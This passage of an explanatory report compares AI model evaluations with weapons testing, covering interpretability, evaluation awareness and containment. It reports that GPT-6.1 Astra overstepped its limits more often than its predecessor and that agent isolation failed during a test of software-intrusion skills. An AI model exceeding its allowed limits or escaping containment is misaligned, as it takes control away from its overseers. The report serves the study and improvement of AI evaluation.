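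| Reading a model's internals | Checking the program's instructions, as GAO did after Dhahran |
| Measuring evaluation awareness | None for fixed software, though crews may be more alert in a trial |

Moving the coin is the closest match because in both cases testers create a situation where the right behaviour and a plausible wrong one give different results.

Comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, revealed the problem because the new model overstepped its limits more often. If both models had done so equally often, the comparison alone would not have revealed it, a weakness the Army's plan shared.

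The methods differ most in what testers can learn by looking inside a system. Nobody can yet trace a model's learned goal the way GAO traced Patriot's clock error, and in *AuditBench* the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model.

Weapons testers fire missiles on ranges, where one that goes astray should land on empty ground. OpenAI isolated its agents for a similar reason, but the isolation failed during a test of their ability to break into software. An evaluation of dangerous skills therefore needs containment that has passed a test against those skills.

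Another difference is that weapons have independent operational testers, whereas OpenAI itself tested GPT-6.1 Astra and decided to shelve it. METR's researchers could investigate the July attack only because the company invited them.
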